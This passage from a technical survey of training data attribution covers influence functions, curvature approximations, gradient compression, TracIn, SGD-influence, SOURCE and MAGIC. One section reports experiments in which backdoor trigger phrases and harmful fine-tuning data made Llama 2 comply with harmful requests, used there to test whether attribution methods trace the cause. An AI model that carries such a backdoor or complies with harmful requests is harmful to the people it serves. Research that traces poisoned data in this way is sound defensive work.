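The bracket measures how far x is from solving the equation, using Hessian-vector products that make no assumptions about layers or independence. The EK-FAC inverse then turns this error into a correction of about the right size in every direction. If the true curvatures in two directions were 100 and 1, and EK-FAC estimated them as 80 and 1.25, its first answer would be off by 25% in the first direction and 20% in the second. With exact products and α = 1, three corrections would bring both errors below 1%, compared with about 460 terms for LiSSA. Noise in real batches requires smaller steps, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer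 than 200 iterations per query.

ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting, to around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging scores over models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. The gain was largest for a convolutional image network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC, although the averaging may explain some of that difference. The largest language model in these tests was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measuring the LDS for it took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

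Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain the gain. When they restricted the scores to high-curvature directions, the LDS fell substantially, so the low-curvature directions contain much of the useful information. Stopping LiSSA after J terms suppresses these directions, because it has roughly the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). Some of the poor results reported for influence functions may therefore be due to solvers that stopped too early.

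### Cheaper training gradients

None of this reduces the computation needed to get a gradient for every training example. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it. One was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 passages that best matched the query under a variant of BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight. But this filter removes passages that influence the model without sharing the query's wording, which are among the most interesting ones.

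The other was to process many queries in a single pass over the training data. That requires keeping all the query vectors x in memory, so they compressed each layer's part of x to a matrix of rank 32. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this means storing 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scores hardly changed, and they could use each training gradient for hundreds of queries.

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, compresses the training gradients instead, so that they can be stored on disk and reused. TRAK also compresses gradients, with a random matrix that acts on the whole gradient, but for a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 compressed numbers that matrix would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra uses two small matrices per layer, P₁ and P₂, and the fact that

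$$(P_1\otimes P_2)(a\otimes b)=P_1a\otimes P_2b$$

It can therefore compress a and b separately, without computing the full gradient. Its matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. Reducing a and b to 64 numbers each would turn the layer's 16.8 million derivatives into 4,096. The curvature matrix for the compressed gradients is then small enough to invert without K-FAC's independence assumption.

In tests with Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and a billion tokens of text, LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of training passage and query per second, against 12.2 for EK-FAC. The paper's headline 6,500-fold speedup compares these two rates and leaves out the one-time pass that computes and stores the gradients. At the reported speeds, that pass takes about 59 hours on one GPU, and scoring 256 queries then takes less than two hours. EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours for the same queries,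 so LoGra is closer to 200 times faster on the first batch. LoGra also used 3.5 terabytes of storage, against 89 gigabytes for EK-FAC.

The compression slightly reduces accuracy. In retraining tests on two small image classifiers and GPT-2, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than plain gradient inner products. The Llama 3 evaluation did not include retraining and relied on reading the top-ranked passages, which often shared a topic with the model's answer. Compression may also make a refined curvature estimate less useful. In *Under the Influence*, which applies K-FAC to compressed gradients of GPT-2-type models, the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution.

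### A closed form for low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. At rank 4, the 4,096 by 4,096 layer has only 32,768 trainable weights. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, used this small size to justify a shortcut. They approximate each layer's curvature by the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of training example i, and then swap the order of averaging and inverting:

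$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_i\Big(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+g_i^\top g_i}\Big)$$

The last expression is exact for each example and requires no matrix inversion, so the scores can be computed using only inner products of gradients. Computation grows linearly with the number of trainable weights in a layer, whereas for exact inversion it grows with the cube of that number.

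The swap can be a crude approximation. The inverse of the average of 1 and 9 is 0.2, but the average of their inverses is 0.56. Kwon and colleagues proved a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of trainable weights in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA. They tested it on RoBERTa-large, a language model for classifying text, at ranks 1, 2 and 4. DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact formula than those of LiSSA or plain inner products, and the correlation generally fell as the rank rose. However, LiSSA ran for only ten iterations, so it was a weak baseline. Agreement with the exact formula also doesn't show that the scores predict the results of retraining.

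### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, let the parameters wander randomly around their trained values, staying mostly where the training loss is low, and record the losses along the way. If the loss on a training example and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together, the example is a proponent. The predicted effect of removing example i is the covariance of the two:

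$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(\theta),f(\theta)\big)$$

The sampler visits parameters with probability proportional to exp(−Σℓᵢ(θ)), apart from a term that keeps them close to θ̂. The derivative of the average of f with respect to the weight of ℓᵢ is therefore −Cov(f, ℓᵢ), where the covariance is taken over the sampled parameters. Removing example i lowers that weight, so it changes the average of f by approximately +Cov(f, ℓᵢ). Near a minimum with an invertible Hessian H, the sampled parameters have a covariance matrix of about (nH)⁻¹, so Cov(f, ℓᵢ) is approximately (1/n)∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, the ordinary influence formula. Cov(f, ℓᵢ) also exists when H has no inverse, and it reflects more of the loss surface's shape than the second derivatives do.

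Each sampling step moves the parameters down the gradient of the loss on a batch, pulls them slightly toward θ̂, and adds random noise. The method works with any differentiable network and has no fitting stage, but it has to compute the loss on every training example and every query at each recorded sample. It therefore suits a small set of examples but is impractical for searching a whole pretraining set.

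On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method matched EK-FAC's LDS but took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling well in language models. On the largest models in Pythia, a family of open language models, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training passages for 18 queries. They did no retraining at that size, so they did not show that the faster scores were as accurate as EK-FAC's. In slides for the ICLR conference, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the method is currently limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and that how to choose the sampling settings is an open problem.

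## Why do influence estimates often disagree with retraining?

Koh and Liang's good result for a small convolutional network did not carry over to larger ones. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining while varying the network's size, its training and the test example. They could compute the Hessian exactly for their smallest networks, which identified iris species in a dataset of 150 flowers. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed influential training flowers one at a time and continued training from the existing parameters.

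For a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.97. Without weight decay, it was 0.51. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it also fell considerably in networks with eight layers. Using LiSSA instead of the exact Hessian made little difference, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

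On image datasets, Basu and colleagues removed each of the 40 training images with the highest scores. The table gives Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
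| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each number comes from a single test image, so small differences may be due to chance. For the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and were much lower for training images with modest scores than for the most influential ones. Weight decay raised the correlation for every network on MNIST but lowered it for three of the five networks on CIFAR-10.

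The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But this result is weak evidence about influence functions, because extra training alone can change the loss by enough to easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68.

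Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that such testing procedures may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also showed two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates tracked the real changes in only one. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests the model had left the minimum where they computed the scores.

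These are good reasons to distrust the exact correlations, especially those from single runs, but they don't show that influence functions work in large networks. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer, which may have hidden some effects of depth, but they also found that correlations fell sharply in larger networks on MNIST.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts. They began with retraining from the original random parameters and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched the influence estimate. At each step, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved, averaging over 20 randomly chosen removals:

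| Source | What changes at this step | Clothing classifier | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Training starts from the trained parameters | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | A penalty keeps the parameters near their old values | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Unfinished training | The model's old predictions replace the labels as targets | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
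| Linearization | Local approximations replace the network and loss | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | LiSSA replaces the exact solution | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.3 |

The distances can be compared only within a column. For logistic regression, all five distances round to 0.000. For the language model, the first three rows account for about 95% of the column's total, so even a perfect solver would leave most of the disagreement.

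The warm-start gap exists because a neural network's loss has many minima, so retraining from the already trained parameters can reach a different one than retraining from scratch. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. More damping makes the equation used to estimate influence easier to solve but widens this gap.

The linearization error was tiny when Bae and colleagues removed single examples but rose sharply when they removed larger shares of the data. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reported that influence functions underestimate group effects even in simpler models, and Rubinstein and Hopkins later found the same. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay reduced all five parts of the disagreement. Depth had no strong effect, unlike in Basu and colleagues' experiments.

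### What influence functions estimate well

Bae and colleagues gave a name to the procedure that remains after the first three changes: the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If θˢ is the trained model's parameters and z the example to remove, the PBRF is the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(y_i(\theta),y_i(\theta^s)\big)-\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

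Here yᵢ(θ) is the network's output on training example i, and λ is the damping. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output lies above a tangent drawn at the old one:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

For the squared loss ½(y − t)², where t is the label, this is ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the label. The first term therefore keeps the model's predictions close to its old ones, whether or not those were correct. The second term raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near their old values. The PBRF thus describes how the trained model would change if it had to partly unlearn one example while changing as little else as possible.

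Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how this differs from retraining. Suppose training stopped when the estimate was 3, short of the true mean of 4. If training then continues to the end without the number 3, the estimate rises by 1.33, to 4.33. Finishing training on all four numbers would have raised it by 1, so the removal accounts for only 0.33. The PBRF and the influence function both give zero, because the model already predicts the number 3 exactly. Zero correctly excludes the rise of 1 from finishing training, but it also leaves out the 0.33 due to the removal.

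In tests on five networks trained on MNIST, influence estimates had Spearman correlations of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from the original random parameters, and 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The removed examples were chosen at random, and their effects may have been too small to distinguish from the randomness of training.

Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, and another of their experiments supports this. They continued training twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. On four datasets, this difference had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence estimates, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 when they continued training only without the example. Much of the apparent failure in tests that retrain from existing parameters may therefore come from omitting the control run that includes the example.

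Whether the PBRF is the right target depends on the user. It works well for finding bad labels. Bae and colleagues gave a tenth of the training images random labels. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence under the PBRF included over 80% of the mislabeled ones, and influence functions did similarly well. The PBRF also suits an engineer who wants to know which examples the current model is sensitive to.

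But an author who asks what a model would be like without their books is asking about a model that never saw them. That model might have reached a different minimum, which the PBRF excludes by design. The same caution applies to Grosse and colleagues' tests of EK-FAC. They used the PBRF as the correct answer, so they don't show that EK-FAC's scores predict the results of pretraining the model again.

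### Predictions fade with further training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence functions and found ways to address four of them. For example, the loss does not have to be convex. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and the Hessian is invertible, there is a nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss is also zero, and the influence formula approximates that point. However, retraining may not reach it.

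Schioppa and colleagues could not rescue the assumption that a small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters. Two runs that differ by one example drift apart, and the gap can compound. The most negative curvature in their image network was about −5. In a direction with that curvature, a gradient step of size 0.01 multiplies the gap by 1.05, so 100 such steps would make it about 131 times as large. Curvature changes during training, so real growth is less regular. Still, they found that the gap grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, and that influence predictions became less accurate as training continued, even with all randomness fixed.

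"Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do" concludes that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not of retraining in general. Influence functions are still useful for repairing a model. In language and image tasks, a few training steps on influential examples corrected wrong predictions.

People who download a model often cannot repeat its training because they have no access to the training procedure or checkpoints. For this situation, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how sensitive the final model is to each training example. The reference test is to train the model further, with suitable adjustments and averaging over runs.

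On tabular, image and text data, methods that use only gradients sometimes approximated the results of further training well, but they became less accurate as that training got longer. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. One likely reason is that the first few steps of further training mostly follow the gradient, while the inverse Hessian describes where the parameters would settle after a long run. An evaluation can therefore favor either kind of method, depending on how much further training it uses.

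### Language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they mostly do not. They used LoRA to fine-tune two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets containing several kinds of examples. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each query was of the expected kind. In the backdoor tests, the expected examples contained the same trigger phrase as the query, which taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The influence methods were DataInf, LiSSA and plain gradient inner products, and the baseline compared the model's internal representations of the two texts. These are the results for Llama 2:

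| Task | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, 50% of training data harmful | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful replies, 8% of training data harmful | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten sentence transformations | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
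| Backdoor with five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

This test favors similarity, because an example can be of the same kind as the query without having caused the answer. The result for harmful replies is stronger evidence, because the harmful examples clearly caused the change. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign data alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture. For Mistral, with 8% harmful data, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 96% of the time, but its top 20 contained only 16.1% of the harmful examples.

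Li and colleagues propose three causes. One is that damping outweighs the curvature, so the inverse Hessian becomes roughly a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to gradient inner products. They argue that this happens because the Hessian has low rank, meaning the loss curves in only a few directions. But low rank is not enough, because the approximation holds only if the damping is much larger than the curvature. With damping of 0.1, for example, the inverse multiplies flat directions by 10 but a direction with curvature 10 by only 0.099. Their methods were also crude, so better solvers might have given better results.

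The second proposed cause is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence methods was unstable across checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

The third reason is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved the parameters the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because they multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient, so they depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

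Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, attribute the disagreement to what the model had learned before fine-tuning and to differences in how well it fits the data at each stage. They average gradient inner products over the fine-tuning checkpoints and subtract the base model's score. They also compare scores for correct and incorrect outputs.

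To test their method, which subtracts the base model's score, Wu and colleagues planted errors in a dataset of news summaries, such as replacing "England" with "China", and tried to trace the resulting mistakes back to them. They measured the AUC, the probability that a planted example ranks above a clean one, which is 50% for random guessing. For the England error in Llama 2, the method reached 93.5%, against 78.4% for BM25 and 58.8% for TRAK. Without the subtraction, it reached 67.9%. The correction seems valuable for fine-tuning, but the method requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and Wu and colleagues did not test its scores against retraining.

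*Under the Influence* checks influence estimates against retraining in small language models. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on the full data and one without the sentences containing a grammatical pattern, and kept the queries that only the full-data model got right. For the largest models, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern when it was "there are few" and similar phrases, but at most 30% did when it was words like "himself". K-FAC did best on all four patterns and plain gradient similarity was generally weakest, so accounting for curvature can help in language models.

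More accurate computation can reduce solver error and the errors from a crude curvature estimate. It can also narrow the proximity gap, since an accurate solver needs less damping. But the influence formula uses only the final parameters, so it cannot account for the starting point, unfinished training or the growing gap between two runs, however accurately it is computed. A method must follow the training run to account for these.

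## Can an example's effect be followed through the training run?

The simplest place to start is a single training step. Suppose a step uses one example z and a learning rate η, which sets the step's size:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

If the step is small, a straight-line approximation gives the resulting fall in the query's loss f:

$$f(\theta_t)-f(\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

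The plain inner product of two gradients therefore estimates the immediate effect of one training step.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a method based on this idea. In its ideal form, TracIn measures the query's loss before and after every training step and credits the change to the example used in that step. These credits add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training. Two identical examples can both receive credit, even if removing just one of them would have no effect.

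The ideal form requires knowing the queries before training, and it cannot divide a step's credit among the examples in a batch. The practical version applies the gradient formula at k saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla f(\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{t_i})$$

This assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. For a small MNIST network, the changes in loss predicted by the one-step approximation closely matched the actual changes, with a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The choice of checkpoints also matters because gradients become tiny once training has converged. A single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

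Garima and colleagues also gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence. TracIn's top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, so the result is weak evidence about influence functions computed for the whole network.

As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, TracIn treats the training set as fixed and divides up the change in loss over time. It does not estimate what would have happened without an example. Nor does it account for the possibility that a similar example might have produced the same fall in loss a few steps later, or that later training might have undone it. In-Run Data Shapley, a later method, also works step by step but divides the credit using Shapley values.

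### Cosine normalization

Like influence functions, TracIn can give outliers with large gradients high scores for almost any query, which *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes as overestimating their influence. The usual remedy is to divide the inner product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(z)=\frac{\nabla f^\top\nabla\ell(z)}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z)\rVert}$$

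Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), an outlier's is (30, 0) and an ordinary example's is (2, 2). The outlier ranks first by inner product (30 versus 4), but the ordinary example ranks first by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.71). Like the normalized influence functions of Barshan and colleagues, cosine scores do not estimate the size of an effect.

Garima and colleagues dealt with outliers by dropping misclassified training examples from their lists. They then looked at the top three opponents for an encyclopedia article about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, which a text classifier had to label as an article about an officeholder. All three opponents were articles about artists with some link to politics, including a boy-band singer who was also a politician.

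### Representer points

Representer points also weight similarities between examples, but they compare the inputs' representations at the network's last layer. This layer multiplies the representation h by a weight matrix W to produce the class scores, s = Wh. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to split these scores among the training examples. The training loss must include a penalty λ‖W‖², and training must have reached a point where the gradient with respect to W is zero. Then

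$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial s_i}h_i^\top+2\lambda W=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i^\top,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial s_i}$$

and the scores for a new input x are

$$s(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(h_i^\top h(x)\big)$$

A training example contributes a lot if its representation resembles that of x and its αᵢ is large because the model fits the example poorly. Its contribution is usually positive for its own class and negative for the others. In one case, a model mistook an antelope for a deer. Many of the training images with the most negative contributions showed antelopes but were labeled as another animal in the picture.

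Ordinary training rarely meets the condition exactly. Yeh and colleagues therefore retrained the last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original model's outputs. For a CIFAR-10 network this took less than a minute, and the sums matched the original outputs almost perfectly. But the sum only breaks down one model's scores. Removing an example would also change the other examples' weights and, if the whole network were retrained, the representations. Garima and colleagues add that the method cannot explain the loss on a query and that it is unclear how to include influence through earlier layers.

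### What later steps do to an effect

To predict the effect of removing an example, one has to account for all the training that came after the example was used. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, did this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the update rule above to random batches. Their method, SGD-influence, estimates how the final parameters would differ if training had left out one example and kept everything else the same, including the order of the batches.

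Suppose z is one of b examples in the batch at step t. Leaving it out shifts the parameters after that step by (ηₜ/b)∇ℓ(z, θₜ). At the next step, the two runs use the same batch but start from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ by approximately the batch's Hessian times the gap. The step therefore multiplies the gap by I − ηH. Repeating this until the last step, T, gives

$$\theta_T^{-z}-\theta_T\approx\Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\Big]\frac{\eta_t}{b}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

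The inner product with ∇f(θ_T) then predicts the change in the measurement. If training uses the example several times, the effects add up.

The last part of the formula is the change that the example made to the parameters. Each factor in the bracket gives the effect of one later step on that change. The factor is 1 − ησ in a direction with curvature σ. Training on later data shrinks the gap between the two runs in directions where the loss curves steeply upward, leaves it almost unchanged where the loss is nearly flat, and widens it where the curvature is negative. TracIn in effect replaces every factor with the identity, and it uses the query's gradient at step t instead of at the end of training.

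Even in a model with one parameter, θ, an example's effect can depend on when it appears in training. Suppose θ starts at 0, the loss is ½(x − θ)², and the learning rate is 0.5. The curvature is 1, so each later step halves the difference an earlier example made to θ. Training on the number 8 and then on 4 moves θ to 4 and leaves it there. Training on 4 alone moves θ to 2, so the 8 raises the final value by 2. In the opposite order, θ moves to 2 and then to 5, so the 8 raises the final value by 3.

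| When training uses the 8 | Push it gives θ | Factor from later steps | Effect on the final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second step | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 | 3 |

The 8 moves θ more when it comes first, because θ is farther from it, but the next step halves that effect. If the measurement is θ itself, TracIn would assign the 8 an influence of 4 when it comes first and 3 when it comes later, so it would wrongly rank the earlier position as more influential.

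Hara and colleagues compared their estimates with the effects of actually removing examples on three datasets of 200 examples each, using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. For logistic regression, SGD-influence scored 0.93 to 0.95, against 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, it scored 0.45 to 0.75, against 0.27 to 0.54. Following the run helped, but the estimates for the network were only moderately accurate on two of the three datasets. Their bound on the error for non-convex losses grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

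The method works backward from the last step and needs the parameters at every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 steps, storing these would take 1.6 petabytes. Hara and colleagues also tried retracing only the last pass over the data. Leaving the examples it flagged as harmful out of that pass significantly reduced errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the shortcut may work less well for data removed from the start.

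### Treating training as a few stable segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces a cheaper method called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each one, so it can estimate them from a handful of checkpoints. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g, the long product becomes a matrix exponential:

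$$S=(I-\eta H)^K\approx e^{-\eta KH},\qquad r=\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\eta KH}\big)H^{-1}g$$

S describes how much of an earlier effect remains after a segment, and r is the effect of removing the example from that segment alone. SOURCE multiplies each segment's r by the S of every later segment and adds the results. It averages over the possible orders of the data, so it can be computed without knowing exactly when training used an example.

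In a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, only 0.005% of an earlier effect survives in a direction with curvature 1, and r multiplies the gradient by almost exactly 1, as the inverse Hessian would (leaving aside the factor 1/n). In a direction with curvature 0.01, about 90% survives, and r multiplies the gradient by 9.5 rather than the inverse Hessian's 100, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to settle in that direction.

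An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, gives nearly the same multipliers, 0.91 and 9.1. Ordinary damped influence functions are therefore roughly equivalent to SOURCE with a single segment, with less damping corresponding to longer training.

The experiments used six checkpoints and EK-FAC, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. On models with up to 120 million parameters, it predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged and for training in several stages. SOURCE can represent such stages by giving each its own segment, which influence functions cannot do.

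### When in training data matters most

In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) keep track of individual training steps. They compute in advance everything in the SGD-influence formula except the query's gradient, and store it as a vector they call a data value embedding. Scoring a training example for a new query then takes a single inner product with that query's gradient.

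To compute the embeddings, they approximate each batch's Hessian by the sum of ggᵀ over its examples, where g is an example's gradient. With batch gradients summed instead of averaged, the embedding e of an example z used at step t is

$$e_t(z)=\eta_t\,g_t(z)-\eta_t\sum_{k>t}\ \sum_{z'\in B_k}\big(g_k(z')^\top g_t(z)\big)\,e_k(z')$$

The computation starts at the last step, where the second term is zero, and works backward. The second term accounts for how later data replace earlier data. For example, an early passage about quantum computing keeps its influence unless many similar passages follow. To save space, the method compresses the gradients with random projections and treats layers separately.

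On a small MNIST network, the embeddings' estimates agreed well with the measured effects of removing examples, while influence functions' estimates agreed very weakly. The method also computed its stored vectors 16 times as fast as LoGra for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, because it reuses gradients saved during training.

In this model, influence per unit of learning rate was very high during a brief warm-up, dropped for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end of training. Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start. Examples from the middle stretch had smaller gradients, and later examples overwrote much of their effect.

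They tested this by choosing training batches whose gradients resembled those of validation data. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, which together make up less than half of the run, worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only during the warm-up, under 4% of the run, gave about half of the improvement. These results are better evidence than the scores alone because they come from actual training. The scores are calculated as if the optimizer were SGD, even when training uses Adam, which has a more complicated update rule.

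Another experiment used a passage from the training set as the query, so the most influential example should have been that same passage. After one pass over the data, GPT-2's top-ranked passage was instead about the history of a war. The exact copy ranked first only after the second and third passes. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that training first used the copy during the long middle stretch.

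### Differentiating the whole run exactly

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes the derivative of the measurement with respect to every example's weight without approximating the Hessian. It fixes the random seed, so its results apply to one particular model. Distributional attribution instead concerns how data change the range of models that different seeds produce.

An algorithm called REPLAY computes the derivative, starting with the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final training state, which includes the parameters and the optimizer's running averages. For each step, from last to first, it retrieves the state and batch, calculates how the example weights affected the measurement through that step, and converts the gradient into one for the previous state. Adding up the contributions gives the exact derivative. REPLAY stores only a few states at a time and recomputes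 the others by rerunning parts of training. For T steps, the number of stored states grows with log T and the computation with T log T.

An exact derivative is useful only if the measurement changes smoothly with the examples' weights, so that doubling a tiny increase in one weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. Developers can often find a smooth variant, but this may take some work. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

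To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. The comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because they estimate the average effect over seeds and the test used a single seed. But the results show that a linear prediction can be nearly perfect for small removals, even in a neural network.

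As with other influence estimates, the predictions get worse as more data is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the data is removed and 0.78 when 5% is removed.

MAGIC's main drawback is that every query needs its own replay, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, much less time than with TRAK or EK-FAC. But 1,000 queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, so the older methods are far more efficient for large sets of queries.

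### Sharing replays among queries

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so replaying a weighted sum of queries gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If two queries depend on the training data in nearly the same way, one replay can give most of the information about both.

When there are k queries but only B replays, the methods measure B different combinations of the queries and use these measurements to approximate each query's scores as closely as possible. After each replay, an additional forward pass through training provides the information needed to fit the scores for every query.

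Their two methods choose the combinations differently. MAGE tries to minimize the total squared error in the scores, so it concentrates on queries with large scores. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts about equally, which suits the LDS. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries after removing 1% of the data, for a CIFAR-10 network and for a language model with 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories:

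| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
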